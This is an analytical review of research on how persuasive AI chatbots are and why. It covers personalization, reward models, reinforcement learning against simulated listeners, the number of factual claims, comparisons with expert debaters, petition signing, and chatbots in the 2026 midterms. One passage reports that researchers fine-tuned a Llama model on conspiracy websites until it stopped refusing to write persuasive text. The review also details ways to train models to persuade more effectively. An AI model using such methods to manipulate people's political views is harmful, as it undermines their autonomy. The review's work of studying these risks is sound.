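Many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- adding the participant's first rating and written explanation to the prompt;
- fine-tuning on conversations of which about half included personal information;
- giving the reward model personal information when it chose between replies.

The last two methods also used details such as age, education, party and political knowledge. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the 8.5-point effect without it. The highest estimate was 0.94 points (0.06 to 1.81), for Llama models with both fine-tuning and a reward model. The reward model's gain for the Llama models was more than five times the average gain from personalization.

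Tailoring helps only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that people mostly respond alike. The design may also understate the benefit of personal information, because participants could reveal it during the conversation even if the model didn't have it at the start. For example, someone who objects to net zero because of energy bills will probably mention them. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of having this information in advance. That benefit might be larger for static messages, which are written without a conversation.

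Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) describe personalization as decisive in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They cite an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than human persuaders without such data. That figure combines the effect of personalization with the effect of replacing a human with a model, so it doesn't contradict the small gain in the UK, where the only difference was whether the system had the data.

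### Training on wins and losses

Best-of-k selection generates many replies for each one sent and leaves the persuading model's weights unchanged. A developer could instead train the model to write better replies on the first try. One method is preference optimization, which uses pairs of texts to make the model more likely to produce the more successful text in each pair and less likely to produce the other.

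To train a model to persuade, Dalmiere and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. Next they fine-tuned it on arguments from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, which records how readers' ratings changed. Finally they applied preference optimization to pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved readers more. They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and rate their agreement before and after each text.

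Fine-tuning on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage alone. Preference optimization added only 0.03, which was not significant. In the UK results, by contrast, fine-tuning did not make models more persuasive, but learning from both successes and failures did.

The two studies probably conflict less than this suggests. The UK study measured how much fine-tuning improved a model that could already hold a normal conversation, while Dalmiere and colleagues measured how much it improved a model that had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites. Much of their gain may come from teaching that model to write an ordinary argument. Their preference pairs also came from the same arguments as the fine-tuning, so the model had little new to learn in the last stage. The experiment as a whole also calls for caution, because the researchers did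 not register their analysis plan in advance and GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, which is surprising given how many earlier experiments found that models could write persuasive messages.

### Practising on simulated listeners

In reinforcement learning, the model holds its own conversations and receives a reward for how well each one went. Training then adjusts its weights towards whatever earned more reward. This requires many conversations, so researchers often use a second language model as the listener instead of recruiting people.

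*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model to persuade a larger one in everyday situations, in areas such as healthcare, personal finance and work. The larger model had a hidden personality, such as that of someone who resists any kind of pressure. A reward only at the end of a conversation would not show which reply had helped, so the researchers also measured progress after every turn. They asked a temporary copy of the larger model three yes-or-no questions, including whether it was more open to the proposal than before. For each question, they subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", then averaged the three results into a belief score between −1 and 1.

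The reward for each turn was half the change in this score, so a reply that raised it from −0.2 to 0.2 earned 0.2. At the end of the conversation, the persuader received larger rewards, ranging from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, along with a separate model's judgement of its strategy. Without these final rewards, the persuader could have kept the listener feeling well understood and never asked for a decision.

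After training, the persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn rewards and 25.8% for the best model that relied on a prompt alone. These are large gains, but the listeners were language models. Zeng et al. (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, also used a simulated listener to train a model to choose strategies for requesting donations. Their reward included a penalty when the listener agreed to donate and then refused.

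A simulated listener is useful only if it changes its mind as people do. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after each message from GPT-5. About half of the people they analysed barely changed their opinions. The others changed theirs sharply at the start and then drifted partway back. Language models given a simple instruction to play the listener did not reproduce these patterns, and they were too responsive to a deliberately naive persuader. The choice of simulated listener also changed which commercial models appeared most persuasive.

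Moore and colleagues built a listener that tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for the simple version. Another language model assigned these scores, so they are weak evidence that the new listener would train better persuaders.

A model trained by reinforcement learning against a simulated listener may learn to persuade the simulator rather than people. Best-of-k selection has a similar weakness, because a reward model also only approximates a listener. But Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on real changes of opinion and tested its choices on thousands of new participants. The 52.5% acceptance rate in simulated conversations has no such link to human opinion, so it can't be converted into points of persuasive effect or compared with the reward model's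 2.32 points.

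## Why the number of factual claims matters

In the UK levers study, the information prompt and the reward model each made models more persuasive and led them to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the extra claims are a key reason for the extra persuasion. They call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density, which is slightly misleading because the measure is a total rather than a rate. A model that makes ten claims scores 10 whether it uses 300 words or 3,000.

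### Counting claims

A fact-checkable claim is a statement specific enough to check against evidence. Here is an invented example: "Heating uses more energy than anything else in most British homes, heat pumps use less energy than gas boilers, and no family should have to choose between heating and eating." It contains two fact-checkable claims and a value judgement, so it adds 2 to the count.

The team used GPT-4o to extract the claims from every persuasive message. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or about 0.7 per message. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 (a correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together). This is good evidence that GPT-4o can tell a message with many claims from one with few. It is weaker evidence that the totals are accurate, since the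 correlation would be just as high if GPT-4o had missed half the claims in every message. All 198 messages also came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Newer models seem to make many more claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with the UK average of 0.7, using the same persuasion prompt on 60 of the same political statements. The researchers think the newer model is the most obvious reason, but they did not compare models directly, and the UK average includes many small and older models.

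### The link between claims and persuasion

For each of the eight persuasion strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the number of claims and the participants' final support. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point rise in support (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, the information prompt's 2.29-point lead over the bare prompt corresponds to seven or eight extra claims.

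They compared randomly assigned strategies rather than individual conversations because a curious participant might ask questions that draw out more claims and might also be easier to persuade. That would create a link between claims and persuasion across conversations even if the claims had no effect.

Across strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The correlation measures how closely the strategies fit a straight line, while the 0.30 figure estimates how much support rises with each additional claim. With only eight strategies, the data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. The paper calls the association strong, which is fair for the 0.76 estimate, but the interval also includes weak correlations.

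Other comparisons also link persuasion to the number of claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 with other prompts. The 500 conversations that the team predicted would be most persuasive averaged 22.1 claims and had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4 points across all conditions.

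The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect on persuasion than the paper suggests. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. For commercial models in the third experiment, an extra 0.32 claims would add about 0.1 points, but the gain was 0.80. Claims and persuasion did rise together, as the paper notes, but most of the reward model's benefit must have come from something else about the replies it chose.

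### What "explained" means

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions (combinations of model, training, prompt and personalization) was associated with differences in information density. The figure was 75% among commercial models and others post-trained by their developers.

The calculation first predicted the average number of claims for each condition using a random forest, a statistical method that combines many simple decision trees. It then used this predicted number, along with people's starting opinions, to predict their final opinions. Using the predicted number instead of the actual count removes the problem of the curious participant, because everyone in the same condition gets roughly the same number.

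The team then compared the result with two benchmarks. One predicted final opinions without any information about claims. The other added the best available prediction of each condition's persuasiveness, whatever the reason for it. Suppose the first benchmark accounts for 70% of the variation in final opinions and the second for 72%. Differences between conditions would then explain 2 percentage points. If adding the number of claims raises the first benchmark from 70% to 70.88%, the number of claims accounts for 0.88 of those 2 points, or 44%. The 44% is therefore a share of the differences between conditions, which are themselves a small part of the differences between people.

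The number of claims can "explain" differences in persuasion in this statistical sense without causing them, because the calculation also attributes to claims the effect of anything that tends to accompany them. Larger models make more claims, but they may also write more clearly and answer objections better. A storytelling prompt reduces the number of facts, but it also makes a machine tell stories that people may find hard to believe. Random assignment shows that the prompt or the model caused the difference in persuasion, but not which of its effects on the conversation was responsible.

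### AI against expert persuaders

If the number of claims matters, AI should have an advantage over even very skilled people, who can't type facts as fast. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted this in the UK levers study, and several of them tested it in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (the "expert comparison").

Participants in Britain rated one of ten policy statements from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. They did not know whether their partner was an AI. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, and their median length was 14 minutes. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them used the information prompt.

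The researchers worked to find good human persuaders and make them try hard. They began with 132 ordinary Prolific workers. They also ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 workers, spanning 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth to take part. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten statements by voting for those they expected to argue best.

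In every group except the ordinary workers, the four best persuaders won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters could also earn a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI. Someone half as persuasive as the AI earned a bonus of £7.50 per conversation.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
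|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | £30 | As above, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

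Of the original 56 debaters, 43 returned for a second experiment and were coached. A coaching tool let them read the prompt of the AI that had beaten them and practise against that AI. It also showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the participant's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

The last two rows of the table understate how much AI's lead over the debaters narrowed between the two experiments. The 4.1-point lead compares the coached debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the other leads use AI's average over three experiments. Measured the same way as the 4.1-point lead, the lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. Much of the narrowing from 6.0 to 4.1 could still be chance, because the debaters themselves improved by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5).

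AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten statements, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average in the first two experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

This is strong evidence that AI is the better persuader in text chats between strangers. The evidence doesn't cover speech, where canvassers and debaters normally work. Speed was also central to the AI's lead, and the chat software may have slowed people down, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

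### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. So in the second experiment, the researchers added an AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed.

Delaying the replies was simple, but the models did not reliably keep to a word limit. The researchers corrected for this by changing each model's target every day. If the goal was 51 words and a model had averaged 61 over the first half of the experiment, its target for the second half would be 41, to bring the overall average back to 51. The slowed AI averaged 55 words per reply and took 92 seconds.

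With the slowed AI, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slowed AI lasted as many turns as those with the normal one, so people leaving earlier does not explain the lost lead.

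A drop of 4.2 points over 25 claims is about 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the 0.30 in the UK levers study. One plausible reason is diminishing returns. Most conditions in the UK study involved fewer than ten claims per conversation, and the fifth new fact a person hears may well change their view more than the thirtieth. But the two studies used different models, statements and participants, so the lower figure is only suggestive evidence of diminishing returns.

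The expert comparison also examined how persuasion varied with the number of claims across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. It measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects, and the figure was almost the same among the human groups alone and the AI groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant remaining advantage for AI over people.

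### Is it the claims themselves?

Besides changing the number of claims, slowing the AI made replies much shorter and added a 90-second wait, during which a participant could lose interest or think of an objection. The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to argue back.

To see what slowing the AI had changed, the researchers looked at how participants rated their conversation partners. With the slowed AI, ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4. The researchers conclude that the limit mainly affected information. This is reasonable, but the other two drops are more than half as large, and people may rate a partner's arguments more highly because they have changed their minds.

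The effect of length is easier to separate from the effect of claims. When the researchers analyzed the number of words and the number of claims together, persuasion was more closely associated with claims. The slowed AI also made about a third as many claims as the normal AI in what appears to be less than a fifth as many words, based on multiplying words per reply by the number of turns.

The debaters provide another test of the theory. After coaching, they made 54% more claims per conversation but did not become significantly more persuasive. This is consistent with the theory because the increase was only about 1.6 claims, from roughly 3 to 4.6. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about half a point, far too little for this experiment to detect.

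The tie between the coached debaters and the slowed AI is harder to explain, because the AI still made about 12 claims to their 4.6. If each claim adds 0.17 points, the AI should have led by about 1.3 points, which is just within the margin of error. If persuasion instead rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, the AI should have led by about 3.6 points, well outside the margin, since tripling the claims from 12 to 37 added 4.2 points. The debaters therefore seem to have persuaded more per claim than the AI did, perhaps by choosing better claims or responding more closely to the participant.

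In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the participant's values or open questions than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied more on information.

Research on conspiracy beliefs comes closest to directly testing whether the number of claims matters. In one condition of *Just the facts*, the researchers told the model to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. It made 17.7 claims per conversation, compared with 26.2 for the standard version, and wrote 588 words instead of 1,226. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 13.8 points with the brief version and 10.9 with the standard one, a difference well within the margin of error. When the researchers told the model to avoid facts and reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

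The study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit from extra claims. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the interval includes the possibility that the brief version was up to 1.5 points less effective. Removing 8.5 claims would reduce the effect by about 1.4 points at the lower rate of 0.17 per claim, which is just inside that interval, and by about 2.6 points at 0.30, which is outside it. The researchers suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot. That could be truer of conspiracy theories than of policies.

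The evidence that factual content makes arguments more persuasive is stronger than the evidence that each claim adds a fixed amount. In several experiments, removing facts made arguments less persuasive. Cutting a model's output from 37 claims to 12, while also reducing its speed and length, had the same effect. No experiment on political opinions has yet changed the number of claims while holding speed, length and relevance constant. The link also applies only to opinions, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no such benefit from information when the aim was to get people to act.

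### Confident language

Another explanation is that AI persuades by sounding confident. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025), people took a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude promoted 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the humans.

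The researchers then looked for features of Claude's writing that might explain its lead. They counted three kinds of words: maximizers such as "completely" and "totally", boosters such as "deeply", and hedges such as "maybe". They also measured length and emotional tone. When they analysed all five features together, only maximizers made a statistically significant contribution, accounting for about 1.4 percentage points of Claude's lead. Length no longer contributed significantly.

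This is weak evidence against the importance of information. The estimate for length was 4.8 points, more than three times that for maximizers, but its wide interval (−1.4 to 10.9) included zero. The researchers did not count factual claims. They caution that their word counts ignore context and that maximizers may be a proxy for other features of Claude's style. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

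The expert comparison measured the same three kinds of words. The AI models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's lead, so confident wording can't explain why AI beat the debaters. Confident wording may still matter in a quiz, where each question has a right answer and people have little evidence except how sure the other person seems.

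### Why more claims might persuade more

The simplest possibility is that each claim shifts a person's opinion slightly. Someone who hears that a policy would cut bills, create jobs and reduce imports has three reasons to support it. If the strongest reasons tend to come early, later ones will have less effect.

Alternatively, most claims may do nothing, and a longer list is more likely to include one that matters to the listener. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of mattering. The chance that at least one does is then 41% with 5 claims, 72% with 12 and 98% with 37. This would also produce diminishing returns, and it fits the conspiracy research, which suggests that having the right evidence matters more than having a lot of it. It would also help explain how debaters could do as well with fewer claims, if they were good at guessing which would work.

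People who can't judge the evidence may also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. In the expert comparison, AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). This fits that explanation, but people who know less will also find more of the claims new. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed with little scrutiny to fade faster, yet in a later follow-up AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders had.

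The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for accuracy. If people respond mainly to the number of claims, including weak or mistaken ones does little to make an argument less persuasive. If persuasion depends on finding the one fact that answers a person's doubt, a model that could identify that fact could persuade just as well with a short, careful argument.

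## Actions, duration and attention outside the survey

Someone can agree with a campaign and still do nothing for it. Signing a petition or giving money takes some effort, and people put it off, doubt that it will help, or are never asked. New facts can change what a person thinks about nuclear weapons without removing any of these obstacles. A technique may therefore change opinions but have little effect on what people do, or get people to act while barely changing their opinions.

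### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments (the petition experiments) with 14,779 UK adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Each used eight real petitions from organizations such as the Woodland Trust and Save the Children. Participants rated their support for one petition, talked with a model for about seven minutes and rated the petition again. In the persuasion groups, the model was instructed to get the participant to sign, while control participants discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. The researchers counted participants as signing only if they then entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organization.

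The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Control participants had the same opportunity to sign, but they hadn't just spent seven minutes on the subject with a model urging them to sign. Part of the increase may come from that attention and the request itself rather than from the arguments.

The team then checked whether the model versions that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of prompt) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

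Most of the eight strategies came from research on how to get people to act. In one, the model helped participants plan when and how they would sign. In another, it led them through a series of small commitments, from a shared value to a promise. A combined prompt described all the other strategies and let the model choose among them. This raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and small commitments (20.6). The information prompt was among the best for changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points.

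Correlations based on so few conditions are very imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong correlation remains possible. Each condition in the first experiment also had only about 430 people, which adds noise that pulls the correlation towards zero. Still, the same conditions were enough to show that how much participants said they had learned correlated strongly with how far their opinions moved (0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), though it had no significant correlation with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

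The direct comparison between strategies is better evidence, because each strategy had a much larger sample. The combined prompt's 7.5-point lead over the information prompt is too large to put down to chance, though its lead over planning could be due to chance. But in the first experiment the information prompts did about as well as randomly chosen ones, raising signing by roughly 12 points compared with 13. The paper's conclusion that information drives attitudes but not behaviour is a little too strong, because models that relied on facts still won many signatures. They won no more than models that used other methods, perhaps because every persuasion prompt began with the same instruction to get the participant to sign.

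### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

The researchers explain the mismatch by distinguishing persuasion, which changes minds, from mobilization, which gets existing supporters to act. In the petition experiments, opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did.

Suppose one participant rates a petition against nuclear weapons at 2 out of 7 and another rates it at 7. Good evidence might move the first person to 4, which is a large change of opinion, but they probably still won't sign. The second person's rating can't go higher, but they may sign as soon as someone suggests it, and more facts about nuclear weapons would add little.

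The researchers checked whether the pattern arose only because supporters had no room to rise on the scale, and concluded that it did not. This part of the analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the pattern fits the size of the effects. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations while signing rose by almost 20 points, so most of the extra signatures probably didn't come from converted opponents.

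Signing a petition also takes only a minute or two, and participants were already at their screens. These results are weak evidence about whether a conversation could get someone to vote or volunteer, which take more time and happen days or weeks later.

### Facts about what a donation achieves

The expert comparison included a test with real money. After a conversation, 2,888 people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some had talked with Claude Opus 4.6, some with one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group had discussed a non-political topic with an AI. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude was prompted to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

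Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). Facts about the action itself, such as what a donated pound pays for, can evidently change what people do. Telling people how many children live in poverty gives them a reason to care about the problem rather than a reason to donate.

The study can't show that such facts work better than other methods, because Claude used only this one strategy. Participants' ratings of their partners don't show this either. They rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about. The largest gap was in helping people plan to act (15.0 points out of 100), ahead of facts about impact (10.3), even though Claude had been prompted only to use the facts. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have given high ratings for everything.

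How much people give may also depend on what the model asks for. In the first petition experiment, where the models asked for a signature, participants gave the organization only about 5 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group. In the study where Claude asked for a donation, it raised giving by about 21 points. The two studies used different models, charities and bonuses, so the comparison is only suggestive. In both, people were giving away small sums they had just received.

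### After five to ten months

Participants in the expert comparison were asked for their opinions again in September 2026. About two-thirds of them (2,782 people) replied, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation, in points | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

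The AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The effect on donations also faded. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Shorter follow-ups suggest a steady decline. In the UK levers study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. In the first experiment of *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a chatbot raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy faded at about the same rate, so rapid fading isn't specific to AI.

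The researchers did not register the long follow-up in advance, and a third of the participants did not return, though the return rate was similar for those who had talked with AI and those who had talked with people. Despite these weaknesses, the small remaining effect is informative, because participants who had merely told researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep it up for months.

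Timing matters because the effect shrinks by 85% in less than a year. If a campaign held its conversations in the spring, little of the effect would remain by an autumn election, while conversations held in the final week would keep most of it. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it, but these experiments tested only single conversations on each issue, and the researchers leave repetition to future work.

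### What it costs to get a conversation

The participants in all these experiments were paid. A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to measure what that costs in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with a model, and in one version they also offered $1 for taking part. They compared the cost with that of recruiting people on Prolific and of showing a persuasive video as an unskippable YouTube ad.

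| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video, YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

An effect of 5 percentage points means one additional supporter for every 20 conversations. At $3.68 each, those conversations cost about $74. The video is far cheaper to show, but on these assumptions it takes 2,000 views to gain one supporter.

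The chatbots look cheaper only because Chen, Kalla and colleagues reduced the video's effect to account for conditions outside a survey but did not reduce the chatbot's. They asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, and used the lowest answer, 1%, instead of the median, 14%. With the median, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14% of its measured size, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530. The researchers acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently, and they found signs that people recruited through Meta were less engaged or persuadable than those on Prolific. Their figures are therefore poor evidence that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than advertisements.

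Few people took up the offer, either. The advertisement offered $1 and had a university's name behind it, but of the 8,253 people it reached, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) makes the general argument that a message's total effect is its effect per person multiplied by the number of people who see it. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. For example, an advertisement that wins over one in 1,000 of its 10 million viewers gains 10,000 supporters, while a chatbot that wins over one in 20 of the 20,000 people it talks with gains only 1,000. On this view, a better prompt or a reward model matters less than access to an audience. Tappin has spent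 years measuring persuasiveness and also co-wrote the UK levers study.

The argument applies better to campaigns that must seek people out than to companies whose chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users. A small change in how such a chatbot argues would reach that audience at no extra cost.

### When a chatbot seems partisan

People who do start a conversation may still discount what the model tells them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed the view with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their mind truthfully. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read the same warning plus facts about political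 donations and remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned the view altogether from 34.4% to 22.1%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, which didn't name a side, made no detectable difference.

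Participants who read the stronger warning wrote longer messages and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. This fits only the weaker form of the theory of motivated reasoning, because the model kept most of its persuasive effect. The warning also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, which would reduce their exposure to AI arguments as well as the arguments' effect.

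Knowing that a persuader is a machine seems to matter much less than thinking it is partisan. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found no significant difference between a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI and one that claimed to be human. A campaign's own chatbot may be at a disadvantage that a general-purpose one can avoid, because it has to tell voters which side it is on. But the bias experiment didn't test campaign chatbots, and it covered economic facts rather than candidates.

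### The 2026 US midterms

Campaigns in the November 2026 congressional elections used language models to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients (1.7%) had a conversation with his chatbot. Vector Political, a firm that provides such chatbots to Democrats, reported more than 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts, or about 1.2%.

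Even if each of Vector's conversations had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed, 3 million texts would have won about 1,750 supporters across all the firm's clients. The true number could be higher or lower, because these figures are based on replies and don't measure changes of mind. Measuring persuasion would take a randomized experiment that included the voters who never replied.

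The firms' methods are also quite different from those that did best in experiments. The founder of Convos, another supplier, told KERA News that its chatbots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question (*Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026). According to CBS News, Convos's chatbots discuss only material the campaign supplies, and Vector trained its chatbots in deep canvassing. Deep canvassing did poorly in the UK levers study, and the AI models in the expert comparison wrote almost 300 words per reply. But a voter who gets a text from a stranger may not read 300 words, as paid participants will. A short question could work better if it starts a conversation that a list of facts would have prevented.

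Convos also scores each voter from 0 (hostile) to 100 (ready to work for the candidate) so the campaign knows whom to contact again. This is closer to mobilization than persuasion, and the petition results suggest it may be a sensible use of the technology.

Many more voters go to a chatbot on their own. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports a Pew survey from October 2026 in which 8% of American adults had used chatbots for information about the elections. It also describes a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users, 36% of whom asked for help choosing a candidate. After users shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

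An audit by Princeton researchers found far fewer recommendations than the Yale study did. In CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked a fixed set of questions from their own accounts in the last days before the vote. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. This is probably because people in the Yale study told the model their views during the conversation, while ChatGPT in the Princeton audit had only information saved from earlier chats. With that memory switched on, answers leaned very slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. That result is preliminary and relies on two AI models that rated the slant. Neither study measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote, but a lean towards the user's own side would be more likely to reinforce existing preferences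 than to convert opponents.

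## What counts as an inaccurate claim

The most persuasive techniques rely on factual claims, so it matters whether those claims are true. The UK levers study produced far too many claims for people to check, so Hackenburg and colleagues used language models to check them. Their accuracy figures depend on how well those models judged the claims and on where the researchers set the cutoff between accurate and inaccurate.

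### Extracting and scoring the claims

GPT-4o extracted the claims, with instructions to leave out common knowledge and to word each claim so that it could be checked without the rest of the message. If a message contained "it cut waiting times there by a fifth", GPT-4o had to fill in the policy, the place and the period. A mistake at this stage would carry over to the checking stage, because the checker saw only the reworded claim.

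The checker was a version of GPT-4o that can search the web. It scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), cited its sources and briefly explained the score. A claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50. The 466,769 claims had a mean score of 77, and 81% of them counted as accurate. The other 19% were about 89,000 claims, or roughly one per conversation.

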